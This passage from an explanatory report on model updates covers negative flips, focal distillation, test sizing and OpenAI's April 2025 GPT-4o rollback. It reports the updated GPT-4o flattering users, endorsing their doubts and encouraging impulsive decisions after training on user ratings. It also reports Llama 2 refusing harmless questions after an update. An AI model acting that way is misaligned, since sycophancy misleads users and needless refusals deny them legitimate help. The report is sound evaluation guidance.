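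| Sharma and colleagues | Yes, until a filter removes the outdated examples | Little or no forgetting in Flask and Poetry, some in Pandas | Best ratio varied, and training length varied with it | Prompting was strong on changed files and weak on unchanged ones |

In the first three studies, training on old and new data together was the best or nearly the best way to gain a skill while keeping general performance. None of them had the kind of conflict that made direct mixing fail in the parser. Sharma and colleagues removed the conflicts first, but their fine-tuning runs differ too much in length to show how much the old data helps.

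Merging worked best for adding one skill or for restoring some of a specialist model's lost abilities. It had problems in all three studies that combined several separately trained models. OP-MIX avoids these problems by using blended adapters only to choose a mixing ratio.

Only Morrison and colleagues deliberately tested nearby unchanged inputs, so good averages in the other studies could hide damage like the exaggerated refusals.

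## How can one tell that the rest of the behaviour has not changed?

An average score can't show that the rest of the behaviour has not changed. In the voice-assistant experiment by Gaddy and colleagues, direct mixing barely taught the update, while training on the new examples alone damaged most of the neighbouring behaviour. Yet their averages over the three groups of inputs were similar, at 49.9% for direct mixing and 51.8% for training on the new examples alone.

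Weighting the groups by how often users send them makes the score more realistic but even less informative. Suppose that an update changes the right answer to 5% of requests, that another 5% are nearby unchanged inputs, and that the other 90% are clearly unaffected. These shares are invented, but a narrow update could easily have them. Fine-tuning then scores

$$0.05\times 62.1 + 0.05\times 39.6 + 0.90\times 78.0 = 75.3$$

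The same sum gives 76.8 for separate heads, 71.6 for direct mixing and 72.0 for the old parser. Full relabelling gets 75.5, almost the same as fine-tuning, although it got 30 percentage points more of the nearby inputs right. Those 30 points add only 1.5 to its score, and it loses 2.2 for doing 2.4 points worse on clearly unaffected inputs, a difference that could be noise. Each group of inputs should therefore be scored separately.

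### Right answers that turn wrong

Even within one group, fixes and new mistakes can cancel out. Suppose a team asks an old and a new model the same 1,000 questions:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 620 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 100 | 200 |

A model's accuracy on a 1,000-question test can rise from 70% to 72% even with 80 negative flips, which are answers that used to be right and are now wrong. The change in accuracy depends only on the number of fixes (wrong answers that became right) minus the number of negative flips, so the same two-point rise could come from 20 fixes and no flips, or from 300 fixes and 280 flips.

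Users may not feel that 100 fixes make up for 80 new mistakes. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of automatic tags in a photo collection. If a search that used to find the right pictures now fails, users can lose more trust than they gain from a better result elsewhere. In the table above, the update does more harm than good if a new mistake does over 1.25 times as much harm as a fix does good. The paper's method uses such a ratio, replacing a stored prediction only when the evidence favours the new label over the old one by more than the chosen factor.

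On multiple-choice tests, some flips are only lucky guesses that ran out. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate their share of all questions as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{old}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{new}})$$

where $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are the two accuracies and $k$ is the number of options. With four options, a model that guesses is wrong three times for every lucky hit, so the old model's 300 wrong answers imply about 100 lucky ones. The new model gets 28% of questions wrong, so guessing would explain about 28 of the 80 flips. The formula assumes that the two models guess independently. A lightly fine-tuned model will often repeat the old model's guess, and the correction then removes too much.

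Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to almost 30 pairs of models, before and after further training. Training on small sets of reasoning examples caused little forgetting. Some models trained on code lost many more correct answers, partly because they replied with a number when the test expected an option's letter. Answering in the wrong format is still a change in behaviour, but it needs a different remedy from lost knowledge.

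### Flips without an update

Some flips occur even when nobody has tried to change anything. *Positive-Congruent Training*, which introduced the negative flip rate for image recognition, compares two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but on 10.4% of the test images one was right and the other was wrong. This implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2%, which is the share of images that the first network got right and the second got wrong.

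Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same in language tasks. When they fine-tuned BERT again with a different random seed, an average of 4.3% of test answers over seven tasks went from right to wrong. Moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy at recognising duplicate questions by 0.35 points, but 2.8% of answers went from right to wrong, eight times the gain. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) extends this measure, the negative flip rate, to outputs with internal structure, like those of the voice-assistant parser. Changing only the seed produced a negative flip rate of at least 1.55%.

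Larger language models also get some questions wrong that their predecessors got right. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained LoRA adapters for the same task on Llama 1 and Llama 2. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, accuracy rose from 72.74% to 72.91%, while 10.27% of answers went from right to wrong. They also count cases where the two models give different wrong answers, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

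A team that retrains from scratch should therefore retrain once on the old data with a new seed and count the flips. Only flips beyond that number are evidence of side effects from the update.

Language models add another source of noise because they usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so the answer to a question can change even when the model has not. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a more careful design, in which both versions answer each of 2,000 questions ten times instead of once. A question counts as changed only if the difference in its success rate is more than 1.96 times the standard error of such a difference. Developers can instead have both models always choose the most probable word, which removes the randomness but tests a setting that users may never see.

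### Training against negative flips

Focal distillation, the main method in *Positive-Congruent Training*, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\sum_i \big(\alpha + \beta\,c_i\big)\,D_i$$

Here $D_i$ is the distance between the new and old models' outputs on example $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the old model got that example right and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=5$, this distance counts six times as much on examples the old model got right. In a test with two small image networks of the same design, this method cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate by only 0.2 points. Combining 16 networks for the old model and 16 for the new one lowered the negative flip rate to 1.70%, but took 16 times as much compute to run.

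Later results on language were more modest. Xie and colleagues cut flips by about a third with a similar penalty. Caciolai, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Regression-Free Model Updates for Spoken Language Understanding*, tested focal distillation for Amazon's Alexa. On a public set of voice commands, it reduced flips in recognising the general topic by 28% and the exact intent by 34%, and accuracy fell by less than one point. When repeated updates added examples of a new label, the penalty slowed learning of that label at first, but the delay did not grow. Schumann and colleagues' interpolation method gets a similar benefit by averaging weights after training.

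Echterhoff and colleagues train an adapter to match the old model wherever the adapter predicts the wrong next word, and to match the ordinary new model elsewhere. This cut flips by 41% in the Llama update and raised accuracy to 79.5%. It did little when the new model was already much better than the old one, and in one such case flips rose slightly.

Like a KL penalty, focal distillation should cover only inputs whose answers are meant to stay the same. Otherwise it gives the full extra weight to old examples that contradict the new behaviour, because the old model's answers match their outdated labels. Caciolai and colleagues tested a related problem by deliberately corrupting labels. Focal distillation still reduced flips in topic recognition, but it increased them in intent recognition, by 32% when three fifths of the labels were wrong.

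A limit on flips can also determine how often a new behaviour is used. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) teaches a trained model to decline questions it can't answer, and sets the threshold for declining according to how many originally correct answers the model would lose.

### What to test

The most valuable test inputs are those closest to the new behaviour. A team can find them by searching the old data for requests that resemble the new examples or share their old label, then have people label them under the new rules. It should keep some of them out of training for the test. For a new refusal policy, the test inputs would include harmless questions that sound dangerous. Direct mixing caused Llama 2 to refuse such questions while its general score held steady.

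Checking behaviour unrelated to the change requires a fixed test set that covers each kind of request, including rare ones. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, also alters test inputs in set ways and checks whether the effect on the model's output has changed between versions. In a pilot with three successive updates, it flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, only one of which was caused by storing a model at lower numerical precision.

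Live requests arrive without correct answers, so a team might try to detect flips from the models' own outputs. Sheng and Lu tested several such signals, including the new model's confidence and the shift in its probabilities, and none worked best across tasks and updates. On one multiple-choice test, confidence separated flips from answers that stayed right fairly well, but only when the researchers already knew which old answers were right; otherwise it did little better than chance. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, which gave a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they discuss. After an update that replaces a behaviour, sending requests back would also restore some of the outdated answers.

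Some traits can't be scored as right or wrong. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 3 kept all the small tests that programmers write inside a Python function's documentation, Haiku 3.5 removed every one, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. A benchmark that only runs the finished code would miss the removal, which could break the work of a team that relies on those tests. One way to catch such shifts is to give the original and modified models the same real prompts and compare the length and format of their replies, how often they decline, and how often they agree with the user. People should also read some of the paired replies without knowing which model wrote which.

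### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not prevent this.

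The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem simply to too much focus on short-term feedback.

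Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had to choose between the good results and the expert testers' impressions, and it released the model.

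The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had just begun to reward. A model that had learned to please its raters would therefore do well in the trial. A test can catch this kind of error only if it measures something that training did not optimise.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on the Sunday after release, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. It has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. This account is the company's own and includes no scores, so outsiders can't judge how strong the warning signs were. Although the update used reinforcement learning with several reward signals rather than a small set of new examples, the same gap in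 testing could occur with any method, because a team usually writes tests for the behaviour it means to change and the failures it already expects.

### How many questions are enough?

A score from a small test is only a rough estimate. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its score on $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is largest at 50% accuracy. The table gives its value there and the smallest drop in accuracy between two models that would be significant at the 5% level, both in percentage points.

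| Questions | Standard error | Smallest drop, different questions for each model | Smallest drop, same questions for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10.2 | 28 | 25 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 14 | 8 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 6 | 3 |

The third column is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference between two independent scores, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one score. The last column uses only the flips. If the update did no overall harm, each flip is equally likely to be a fix or a new mistake. For 100 and 500 questions, the column assumes that one answer in ten flips. Ten flips in 100 questions are then significant if at least nine are new mistakes, a net drop of eight points. With 24 questions, a significant result takes six flips, all of them new mistakes. The smallest test in the code-repository study by Sharma and colleagues had 24 questions, so it could have missed a drop of 20 points.

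These thresholds are optimistic, because a real drop of exactly that size would be significant only about half the time. If each model answers different questions, a drop has to be about 40 points to be detected four times out of five with 24 questions per model, 20 points with 100 and 9 points with 500. Using the same questions for both models helps most when few answers flip between right and wrong. If 4% flip, about 800 shared questions are enough to detect a two-point drop four times out of five.

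Even if none of $n$ randomly chosen questions flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, which is 3% for 100 questions and 0.6% for 500. At 0.6%, an assistant that answers a million requests a day would give 6,000 new wrong answers.

Splitting the test into more groups makes it easier to see where damage occurs, but it leaves fewer questions in each group and produces more false alarms. With 20 groups tested at the 5% level, about one will look worse by chance. Before changing the training, a team should therefore use new questions to retest any group that looks worse.
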